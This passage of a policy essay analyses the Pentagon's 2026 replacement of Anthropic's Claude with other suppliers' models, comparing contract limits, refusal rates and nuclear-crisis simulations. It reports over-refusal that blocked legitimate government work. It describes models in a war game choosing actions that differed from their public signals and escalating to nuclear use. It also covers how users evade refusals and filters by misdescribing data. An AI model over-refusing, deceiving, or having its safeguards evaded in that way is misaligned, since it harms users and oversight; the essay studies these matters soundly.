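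A migration can't go backwards from nearly 100% to 90%, so either at least one figure was imprecise or the two officials were counting different things, perhaps systems in one case and the amount of work done on them in the other. Neither figure came with a list of systems, so the remaining 10% could be a few neglected office tools or the tasks for which nobody had found a good substitute. The two accounts agree about Maven, the hardest known case, but both came from a department with an interest in showing that it could manage without Anthropic.

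In mid-July the Air Force told many of its largest suppliers to remove Anthropic's products from the software behind their weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing all Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to "stand by". The Philadelphia Inquirer presented the reversal as a sign that Hegseth was struggling to punish the company without weakening the military. But the Air Force's message tied future guidance to the litigation, so legal caution could explain the pause equally well. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't rely on a single language model for any part of its work.

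On this evidence, premise 1 holds for the work Claude did in Maven and similar systems. No official proposed doing without a language model. The Department had a willing supplier within hours and, if its account of Maven is right, replaced Claude there in under six months. The chance that the government finds a replacement, *s* in the earlier calculation, was very close to 1.

### What officials said about quality

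It is easier to find a replacement for Claude than to find a good one. Michael told reporters that military users of Maven who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". But he had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and was defending the ban in public, so he had an incentive to pass on good reviews and leave out bad ones. The comparison was also uneven if the Department stopped installing new versions of Claude after March, because users would then have been comparing recent models with an older one.

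Even an impartial survey of users would not establish how reliable these systems are, which is the most important question. An analyst can tell whether a summary is clear and arrives quickly, but often can't tell whether the model left out the one report that contradicted the rest. For a system that suggests targets, evaluators need to know how often it is wrong, in which situations, and whether its users notice.

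The Pentagon's formal comparison was also based on users' preferences. In early March, the Department began asking 25 "power users", people who already relied heavily on its AI tools, which models served them best, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). The participants came from five military theatre commands and tried models from OpenAI and Google on a platform separate from Maven. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) also lists Grok among the models tested. A senior official said users had resisted the change less than the Department expected, but would not share any metrics or interim rankings.

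Twenty-five people can find obvious problems and suggest which tool suits which job, but they are too few to show which of two closely matched models users prefer. If 16 of the 25 preferred one model, the true share among all users could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, even if the 25 were a random sample. In fact they were heavy users, who know how to get good answers from a model. The official noted that different models answered the same prompt differently and that adjusting the prompts improved the results, so a less skilled user would get less out of the same model.

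Operators' familiarity with a model also matters for safety. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, worried about the first months after the switch. Every model makes characteristic mistakes, and operators who had spent months with Claude knew which of its answers to check twice. With a new model, they may look for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's. The state therefore loses some practical oversight whenever it changes models, however cautious the new supplier is. The loss should shrink as users gain experience, unless the Department changes models every few months.

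One official's testimony seems to conflict with Michael's, but the official was complaining about GenAI.mil, the Department's platform for unclassified work, rather than the models replacing Claude. Speaking anonymously to Vincent, the official described paying for Claude at home and doing in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil had no API, the connection through which other software can call a model, and the official couldn't build agents on it or use it within an email inbox. With those features, the same model might have made up most of the time difference. The official also hadn't lost a better tool, because the Department and Anthropic were still negotiating Claude's arrival on GenAI.mil when they fell out.

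### Mythos and the limits of replacement

The strongest evidence that Anthropic was hard to replace is that agencies asked about using its new model, Mythos, while the government was arguing in court that the company's products were dangerous. Several had approached the Office of Management and Budget by mid-April, a little over a week after Anthropic announced the model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The departments of Energy and the Treasury help to protect the electricity grid and the financial system, and Mythos could show them where companies and local governments were open to attack.

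The National Security Agency already had Mythos, two sources confirmed to Axios for *Scoop* (2026), and one said its use was spreading within the Defense Department. Anthropic had limited Mythos to around 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities, so the agency could not have bought it on the open market. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by August the agency was using versions of it on an "experimental" basis to test the military's own networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A senior official who had recently left the government said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". The Department still forbade the use of Claude for intelligence analysis and writing code.

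This conduct is better evidence than praise because it embarrassed the government in its own lawsuit. An agency would hardly have taken that risk for a model it could easily get elsewhere. Still, the accounts came from anonymous officials, some of whom wanted the feud to end, and one administration official accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" about hacking to win friends in government. Michael said in May that he expected rivals to release models with similar capabilities every month or two. The agency's continued use of Mythos in August doesn't prove him wrong, since it had reason to finish critical tests already under way even if a rival had caught up.

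How easily the government can replace a supplier therefore depends on the task and changes over time. Several companies could supply a model to summarise intelligence reports, but in April 2026 the government evidently had no equal substitute for a model that could find unknown flaws in software. In the earlier calculation, losing a supplier that is hard to replace could leave the government without the system. In this case, the government kept using Anthropic after excluding it, and Anthropic was willing to provide the model.

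Neither of the two Anthropic limits in dispute covered cyber operations. One administration official told Axios that every agency except the Department of War wanted Anthropic, because an agency worried about attacks on the grid had no stake in the dispute over weapons. The Department would have to use another developer's model for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the uses Anthropic had tried to restrict.

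### One supplier or one kind of supplier

Michael said in September that before its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon "was solely reliant on one model," which he considered a mistake regardless of the dispute. He wanted several models because the leading one changes every month, or even every week, and soldiers with only one would be stuck with a worse tool if it fell behind. There is some evidence that the Department can now move at that speed, as an official claimed in August that it had integrated a version of Gemini within four days of the model's commercial release.

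This is a good argument for adding suppliers, but not for removing one. A department that fears depending on a supplier that has fallen behind should want access to every leading developer, including Anthropic, whose newest model the National Security Agency was reluctant to lose. Michael's case for keeping Anthropic out rests instead on his view that the company's ideology may be incompatible with the Department's mission. He still held that position in October, when he said that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion, as Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*.

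A buyer with several suppliers can still depend on one kind of supplier. If four AI developers accept the same "any lawful use" clause, the Department can drop any one of them and carry on, but it has no supplier whose contract prohibits some lawful uses.

Having several suppliers helps with some parts of oversight, even if their terms are identical. An agency that finds a serious fault in one model can switch to another, and it can compare the models' answers. Suppose two models are asked whether the vehicle in an image is military, and each is wrong on 10% of images. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1% of images, and their disagreements will alert a human reviewer to the other mistakes. If the second model is wrong on half of the images that fool the first, perhaps because the two learned from similar data, both will be wrong on 5%. Officials therefore need to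 measure how much the models' errors overlap, not just count the models.

Adding models also leaves other dependencies in place. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT and Grok in Maven gave the Department a choice of models, but it still depends on Palantir for the platform itself. If the platform selects data badly, every model will work from the same faulty selection.

Identical terms preserve neither outside restraint nor variety in the rules. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, studies how contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI in place of laws and regulations, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). Where contracts set the rules, a standard clause written by the Department applies the same rules to all its suppliers. Companies may also object less often, because each knows that another can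 replace it on the same terms. Michael's supporters would reply that an elected government should write the rules. That argument is stronger if Congress and the courts can see how the Department uses the models, but adding suppliers to a classified network does not by itself show them this.

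## Whether the replacements accept fewer limits

Every company that took over classified AI work in 2026 accepted some version of the "any lawful use" term, but the rest of their contracts differ. Premise 2, that a replacement supplier sets fewer limits than Anthropic did, may therefore be true of some companies but not others. A developer can restrict its model by contract, by training it to refuse certain requests, and by being careful about what it builds and releases. It can be strict in one of these ways and lax in the others.

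### OpenAI's contract

The day after reaching its agreement, OpenAI published the main clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Department may use the models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, its operational requirements and established safety protocols. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where the law or the Department's rules require human control.

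Anthropic's terms had prohibited lethal autonomous warfare altogether, whereas OpenAI's clause prohibits it only where another rule already does. Those other rules are loose. In a July letter to Hegseth, US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Department's own policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike.

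Amodei objected that Hegseth could rewrite that policy on his own, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. OpenAI answered that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. A sentence about testing weapons before deployment dates the directive 25 January 2023, but the clause about human control has no date.

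The first version's surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", but only in line with existing legal authorities. Employees and the public reacted badly, and Altman admitted that the hasty deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger language, which says the models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers. Intelligence agencies within the Department, such as the National Security Agency, can't use the models without a new agreement.

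The reference to bought data matters because, according to Warren, the Department regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. But lawyers told the Financial Times that words like "intentional" and "deliberate" could still allow incidental surveillance. For example, an analyst searching bought phone-location records for a foreign agent might process the movements of thousands of Americans without deliberately tracking any of them. The terms may also have changed since. Two days after the revision, OpenAI's national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said the safeguards were "still being negotiated", and in July Warren was still asking Hegseth whether the February language was in force.

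### The charge of "safety theater"

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The company relied more on how it would supply the models than on the agreement's wording. The models would run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" of filters and monitoring software that OpenAI would control and update. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would help the government, safety researchers would be involved, and the company could end the contract if the Department broke its terms.

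Amodei attacked this account in a memo to more than 2,000 Anthropic employees. He thought such safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. A model lacks information on whether a human will review its output before anyone acts on it, whether the data it is analysing concerns Americans or foreigners, and how the user obtained that data. A user may be able to get around a refusal just by describing the data falsely.

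The percentages in Amodei's memo were a rival's guess. Fortune (2026) reported that he wrote it within hours of losing the government's business, called Altman's public statements "straight up lies" in it, and apologised after it leaked. His technical argument is still sound, but it applies equally to Claude's trained refusals and OpenAI's filters.

OpenAI has the better case on monitoring. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the software couldn't intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic therefore had no way to check whether its clear rules were being followed. OpenAI accepted vaguer rules but says it can check compliance. This comparison doesn't settle whether either arrangement could restrain a military that wanted to ignore it.

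OpenAI also argued that a cloud-only deployment makes fully autonomous weapons impossible, because such weapons would need to run the model on board. That is reasonable for a drone that has to keep operating after it loses its data link, but less convincing for software at a headquarters that selects a target and sends the order to fire over a network.

### Google, xAI and the later entrants

Google signed in late April, two months after OpenAI. Its reported terms allow "any lawful government purpose" but state that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. The clause expressly covers target selection, which the published parts of OpenAI's contract do not mention. But Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute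 for Law and AI, said that "should not be used for" has no legal force, so the Department could ignore it without breaching the contract, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, added that "appropriate human oversight" need not put a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The oversight condition can also be read as applying to mass surveillance, which would permit mass surveillance as long as it was supervised.

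The agreement also denies Google any "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and Google agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", as quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A Google spokesperson replied that the company remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

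Elon Musk's xAI was the first to sign, before the break with Anthropic. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. The company did not respond to requests for comment, and its contract is not public.

The May agreements added Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and a start-up called Reflection. Warren's letter also lists Oracle, which brings the total to eight. Some of them, such as Amazon and Microsoft, mainly provide computing infrastructure rather than models (Curry, 2026, *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*). According to Warren, the Department has told Congress nothing about the substance of these contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use".

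| | Anthropic, before the break | OpenAI | Google (reported) | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses within Anthropic's policy | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful use" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Banned where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used" without appropriate oversight | Not public |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | First version: no "unconstrained monitoring". Revised: no deliberate surveillance, including with bought data | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance, perhaps only if unsupervised | Not public |
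| Supplier's view of use | None | Own monitoring software, cleared staff | None on classified networks, according to The Next Web | Not public |
| Control of safeguards | Anthropic trains the model but can't alter it once deployed | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google adjusts filters on request | Not public |
| Who decides what is lawful | Limits applied to lawful uses too | Published text names no arbiter; OpenAI can leave after a breach | The government, with no supplier veto | Not public |

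On contract limits, premise 2 is true of Google. It is probably true of xAI, although a clause that hasn't been made public might prove otherwise. OpenAI is harder to judge because it gave up the flat bans but kept more control over the running system. In the earlier calculation, where *a* and *b* are the shares of misuse that the old and new suppliers' limits prevent, OpenAI's *b* could be higher than Anthropic's *a* if OpenAI's monitoring works, and close to zero if Amodei is right about that monitoring. The loosest contract on the network matters more than the average one, because the Department can give a task to Google or xAI if OpenAI's terms get in the way.

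### How often the models refuse

Contract limits depend on people obeying them, whereas a model trained to refuse certain requests can do so when a user types one. If Anthropic's caution extends to its models, Claude should refuse more military requests than its replacements do.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions without AI, choosing realistic, common queries that a model might treat as unsafe. Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and a second model sorted the flagged replies into refusals, vague deflections and admissions of ignorance. Three different models used as judges agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time.

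| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 (OpenAI) | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (Anthropic) | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |

OpenAI's model refused about twice as often as Claude 4.5 Opus, which had the same refusal rate as Grok 4. Settings also made a large difference. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 83.3% of the questions when it reasoned before answering and 41.6% when it didn't.

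The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, one of the start-ups that hoped to gain from Anthropic's removal. It sells military models, so it benefits when the large developers' models refuse often. That gives it a reason to pick provocative questions, but no obvious reason to favour Claude over ChatGPT. The veterans looked for questions likely to cause trouble, so GPT 5.2's 95% refusal rate does not apply to ordinary military work. On *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of questions about military doctrine, all the models tested rarely refused, and Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, declined only 1.1% of questions. The few refusals tended to be on grave subjects, such as when troops may open fire and how they must treat detainees.

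A bigger problem is that both tests used public versions of the models, and military customers may get different ones. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Google has now promised to adjust its filters on request. OpenAI says it isn't giving the Department models without safety training, but a model with safety training could still refuse far fewer than 95% of a soldier's awkward questions.

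A high refusal rate isn't the same as caution. An officer who asks how a terrorist group builds its bombs may be trying to protect a convoy, and refusing to answer would then prevent no misuse. A careful developer might well train its model to refuse fewer such questions and to distinguish better among the rest. The Department could therefore replace Claude with a model that refuses more requests overall but helps with misuse that Claude would have refused.

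### How the models behave in simulated crises

Studies of simulated crises come closer to testing judgement, because they measure which action a model recommends. The largest is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. The team varied which country faced the decision and how alarming the description was to produce 9,514 prompts, then ran each prompt five times on each of eight models. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

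Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to use nuclear weapons and was among the least forceful models in a crisis, although like all the others it sometimes chose to threaten their use. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview declined to escalate in 58% of its answers, more than any other model, but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9%. When the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 4.2 percentage points more often. The same sentences had no significant effect on Claude.

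The other scenarios fit less well with the idea that a cautious developer makes a cautious model. Claude refused to cooperate with arms control agreements more often than five of the seven other models, while GPT-5.2 was among the most cooperative. On another country's nuclear programme, Claude chose not to intervene in 48% of its answers, the highest share of any model. Not intervening might be restraint or complacency, depending on the programme, and Jensen and colleagues deliberately set no correct answers.

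The models were also inconsistent. Claude and GPT-5.2 each gave the same answer all five times to only 47% of the escalation prompts, compared with 72% for Gemini. A commander who got a restrained recommendation from Claude could not be sure of getting it again.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, of King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players publicly signalled an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude won 67% of its games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won 50% and Gemini won 33%. Claude won every open-ended game but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game and won 75% of those with a deadline. Payne writes that one model seemed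 passive until a deadline threatened it with defeat, then became a "calculated hawk" willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. This description matches GPT-5.2's record.

Claude, the model from the more cautious developer, was the most successful competitor in a contest built to produce a winner. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, so Claude did not win by backing down. This result doesn't contradict the benchmark, which tested a later version of Claude with single questions and no opponent, but it makes it hard to call Claude the restrained model in general. Neither study included Grok, so the Department cannot learn from them whether the supplier with the least known contract also has the most aggressive model.

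Premise 2 is therefore much weaker for model behaviour than for contracts. The best evidence for the premise is Claude's record on nuclear use, but every model in the benchmark avoided nuclear use in at least 98% of its escalation answers, so the differences are small. None of these studies tested domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare, the uses in dispute.

### Safety practice beyond the contract

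Developers also differ in how carefully they decide what to build and whom to supply. OpenAI said it had stayed out of classified work at first because its safeguards weren't ready. It also added a limit on automating high-stakes decisions, such as "social credit" scores for citizens, which was not part of Anthropic's dispute. The contract enforces this limit only where existing rules require a human to decide. These claims come from OpenAI itself, but they are specific enough for a customer or a legislator to check.

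The evidence on Google is mixed. In February 2025 it removed a passage from its AI principles that had excluded weapons and surveillance. A year later it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, in which it had already advanced. The Next Web reported that Google told the government it lacked resources, but that records seen by Bloomberg showed the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google evidently still has people who can stop a weapons project. They have less information to review when the company sells general access to a model and can't see how the customer uses it.

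There is no comparable account of the safeguards that came with xAI's Grok. Reflection is even harder to assess because, as Warren noted in July, it had not yet released a model publicly. Outside researchers can at least query the public version of Grok, but they had no public Reflection model to query when the Department admitted the company to its classified networks.

Warren called the speed of these admissions "alarming" because the Department had not told Congress what testing it had done or how it would prevent mistakes. She asked how the xAI contract differed from the others, why officials had chosen Reflection, and how they compared the accuracy of different companies' models. The Department cited as evidence of success that more than 1.3 million employees had used its AI tools, writing tens of millions of prompts in five months. Those figures show that the tools are popular, but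 not whether Grok is at least as safe as Claude.

### What the other suppliers dared to ask for

If the government's treatment of Anthropic frightened other developers, it may have changed their contracts as well as ending Anthropic's. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had "never raised" such concerns can't be evidence of this, because he made it three days before the ban. The remark may also have been inaccurate. The day before he made it, Axios reported that talks with OpenAI were "not close" to a deal because the issues were complex, and that one source didn't know whether OpenAI would accept the "all lawful" standard. OpenAI later said that it shared both of Anthropic's limits. Hegseth was also bargaining at the time, and he told Amodei in the same meeting that these vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Department.

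Most of the direct evidence of fear comes from people who supported Anthropic in court. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology associations argued that for three decades Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where they can, largely on the seller's ordinary terms. They wrote that companies will "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk if an agency can turn a disagreement about those terms into a security finding. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers.

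These briefs are advocacy, and the associations' argument implies that companies will leave rather than stay and ask for fewer limits. The largest companies did not leave. Nine days after the associations filed their brief, the Department announced its new round of classified agreements. At least three of the companies on the list, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, belonged to an association that had signed the brief.

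The order of the contracts is more informative. OpenAI reached its agreement on the day of the ban, just after the Department had condemned the only model working on its classified networks, and strengthened the terms three days later. The exclusion did not stop it from asking for limits. Google had less success. In mid-April it was still pressing for terms banning domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage. About two weeks later it signed a contract saying that the Department "should not" do these things.

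Google may have retreated because it feared the same fate as Anthropic, or because of its own priorities, since it had already dropped its pledge against weapons work. A third possible explanation is that by April the Department had agreements with OpenAI and xAI and no longer needed Google badly. This would fit the earlier point that a buyer with many suppliers has little reason to accommodate any one of them. Officials seem to have understood the advantage of having several suppliers. Warren quoted a New York Times report that they hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections to the "any lawful use" standard.

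OpenAI may have won one term that Anthropic could not. Amodei wrote in his memo that, near the end of the talks, the Department offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Anthropic refused because the phrase described exactly the surveillance it feared most. Days later OpenAI announced its clause on commercially acquired data. The two are not equivalent, because a ban on analysing bulk data would cover an analyst searching phone records for a foreign agent, while a ban on deliberately tracking Americans might not. The Department may also have given up little by accepting OpenAI's clause, because the same revision excluded its intelligence agencies from the agreement. Amodei's is the only public account of the requested deletion. Warren asked Hegseth whether any of the eight companies had received terms that he had not offered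 Anthropic.

The Department may even have been ready to give Anthropic something similar. Michael sent his "very close" email two days after OpenAI's revision, and Judge Lin thought the record plausibly showed that officials would have quietly made a deal after punishing the company in public. On her reading, the government punished Anthropic for airing the dispute, and giving in on the last day would not have prevented that. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim that the government had acted because of Anthropic's speech, so suppliers can't be sure what conduct might be punished. A prudent company would still conclude that it is safer to object in private. It might win as many concessions that way as OpenAI did, but Congress and the public would be less likely to learn about its concerns.

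## Whether a supplier's limits restrain the state, and whether they should

The terms that OpenAI and Google won matter only if a supplier's terms change what the armed forces do. Premise 3 is that Anthropic's terms would have done so. Both sides acted as though two clauses mattered a great deal, but Anthropic told the court that it had no technical means of enforcing either.

### What Anthropic could see and stop

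Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy for the Department was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't read the Department's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov recorded, and it couldn't alter a model or shut it down once the Department was using it. To change how Claude behaved, Anthropic had to train a new model, which the Department could decline to install.

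Anthropic supervises commercial customers more closely than the military. The ordinary version of Claude has real-time safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. So the military, which could do the most damage with Claude, was among the customers Anthropic could supervise least.

The government retreated from Michael's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war, and then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It did not claim that its audit of the company's existing software had found any malicious change. In its later filings, the government focused on future versions, arguing that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral judgements into the next model, whatever rights the contract gave the Department.

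The D.C. Circuit majority took the worry about future versions seriously. Anthropic had denied having a "kill switch", but the judges answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Katsas had made a similar point at the May hearing. He said it didn't matter whether the court considered the current model or the one the Department would need three months later, because AI would by then be "totally different from the AI of today".

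The Department's own tests of each new model reduce this risk, because they should reveal any common refusal, but a rare one is harder to find. Suppose a new model refuses one in every 1,000 requests of a certain kind. A test of 500 such requests has a 61% chance of missing the problem, and testers would need about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The Department therefore had some reason to fear surprises from the next Claude, but it has the same reason to fear them from the next ChatGPT or Grok, since OpenAI and xAI also shape their models through training. By the government's own account, Anthropic was different because the Department no longer trusted it.

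### Refusals by the model itself

A trained refusal can take effect without anyone at the developer knowing, and the user then has to reword the request, find another tool or give up. Katsas described two forms of this training in the D.C. Circuit opinion. Anthropic prevents Claude from performing certain tasks, such as making biological or chemical weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles that includes respect for individual privacy and political freedom. A model trained to respect privacy might refuse to compile surveillance files on thousands of citizens.

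The best evidence for premise 3 is Katsas's finding that such restrictions had more than once interrupted government users' work. But the incident that the government repeatedly raised before Lin involved refusals by the commercial model at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, so it is a poor example of restraint on the military. Lin found no sign that the agency thought the refusals malicious or even careless, or that it was dissatisfied with Anthropic's solution. The refusals probably obstructed legitimate work. If so, they added nothing to *a*, the term in the earlier calculation for the share of misuse that a supplier's limits prevent.

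The episode also shows that a government customer can get rid of a refusal by complaining until the supplier changes the model or provides another. A health agency with a good reason should be able to do this. But a trained refusal then lasts only as long as the supplier is willing to defend it, and how easily it can do so depends partly on the contract. A supplier whose contract has a clause against mass surveillance can point to that clause, but one that has promised "any lawful use" has little basis for keeping a refusal that blocks a lawful task.

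Lin's account of the facts includes no case of Claude refusing to take part in either disputed use. Refusals could still have occurred without Anthropic knowing, because the users worked on classified systems and Anthropic couldn't see their prompts.

### What a contract limit does without monitoring

A clause that the supplier can't monitor may still influence the people who have to follow it. Suppose an intelligence unit wants to use Claude to sort through many Americans' messages. Its lawyers check the terms first. If they find a clause against mass surveillance of Americans, they have to advise whether it covers the project, and a cautious commander may scale the project back. Without the clause, the lawyers would check only the law and the Department's own rules.

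Their advice also leaves a record, so an inspector general who investigates two years later can ask who knew about the clause and why they thought it didn't apply. An analyst who objects to the project can report that the unit has broken a specific promise, which is easier to investigate than a general complaint that the work seems wrong. The Department's platform partners had agreed to Anthropic's policy too, so a contractor that noticed a breach had a business reason to report it. If the breach became public, Anthropic could end the contract, and journalists could explain the breach easily.

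Each of these effects depends on a person who knows the terms and is willing to act on them. Secrecy leaves fewer such people and makes it riskier for them to talk. An unmonitored limit therefore restrains an official who wants to follow the rules far more than one determined to break them. Its overall effect is hard to measure, because there is no public record when a lawyer quietly narrows a project.

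The closest thing to a public test came after the US operation on 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny summarises media reports in the court record that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role. Michael told the courts that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude, and that this made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. The D.C. Circuit majority treated the episode as a dispute over whether the contract prohibited the use, which left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

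Lin read the episode differently. She noted that Michael had not identified any attempt by Anthropic to stop the use. The administrative record didn't show whether the executive was asking about Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Department that the company had no objection. In his own memorandum, Michael described the use as "clearly permitted" under the existing terms.

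In this case, Anthropic's involvement led to a question but no restraint. The executive can't have learned of the use from the prompts, and must have relied on another person or a news report. Information from such sources will often come too late to prevent anything. The question was an example of voice, in Hirschman's sense, and the Department later cited it as a reason to distrust the company.

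| | Contract limit | Trained refusal |
|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | Someone who knows the clause applies it | The model declines a request |
| What Anthropic could see in the Department's use | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |
| How a determined official could get round it | Ignore the clause or read it narrowly | Reword the request or misdescribe the data |
| Common failure | Vague words leave its scope uncertain | It blocks legitimate work |
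| How the government could openly remove it | Renegotiate or change supplier | Ask for a different version or change supplier |

The Department's spokesman said it wanted neither of the disputed uses. If that was true, Anthropic's clauses were preventing little or nothing in February 2026, although they would have bound later officials with different plans. The effort the Department put into removing them might mean that it expected them to restrict it, or equally that it objected to any supplier setting terms. Premise 3 is plausible, mainly because a clause gives lawyers and conscientious staff something to act on, but the public evidence doesn't show that Anthropic's limits ever prevented misuse. A cautious estimate of *a* would be above zero but fairly low.

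### The objection from democratic authority

A supplier's limit might be illegitimate even if it worked perfectly. When Trump announced the ban, he accused Anthropic of trying to make the Department obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". After the D.C. Circuit let the designation stand in April, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that control belonged to the commander-in-chief, not to a technology company, according to a Fox News report on radio station WFMD's website.

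Behind these statements is an argument that doesn't depend on the insults that came with it.

1. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how a state fights and gathers intelligence, because voters can hold them responsible.
2. A company's executives answer to its owners and customers, and voters can't remove them.
3. A supplier that forbids lawful uses takes part of the decision away from those officials and so holds a private veto.
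4. The public has no control over that veto, so it adds nothing to public oversight.

On this view, the state should refuse to buy on such terms. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer said a company can't expect to benefit from becoming embedded in military systems while reserving "a private veto over lawful operations". In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the institute added that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

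The majority took a similar view of who should weigh the dangers. Katsas wrote that "in our Republic" the task of balancing the competing risks belongs to the president and the defence secretary (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" with Anthropic instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor.

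The objection applies even if Anthropic is right about autonomous weapons, and the majority said it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". Another developer might sincerely oppose a military alliance and forbid the use of its model to defend one of the allies. People who welcomed Anthropic's limits might be appalled by that restriction, although both companies would be refusing a lawful use on principle. Anyone who defends suppliers' limits because they like Anthropic's has to explain how they would treat limits set by a developer whose values they reject.

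Premises 1 and 2 are hardly disputed. Amodei accepted that the Department makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to restrict use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, but this doesn't make its executives answerable to voters.

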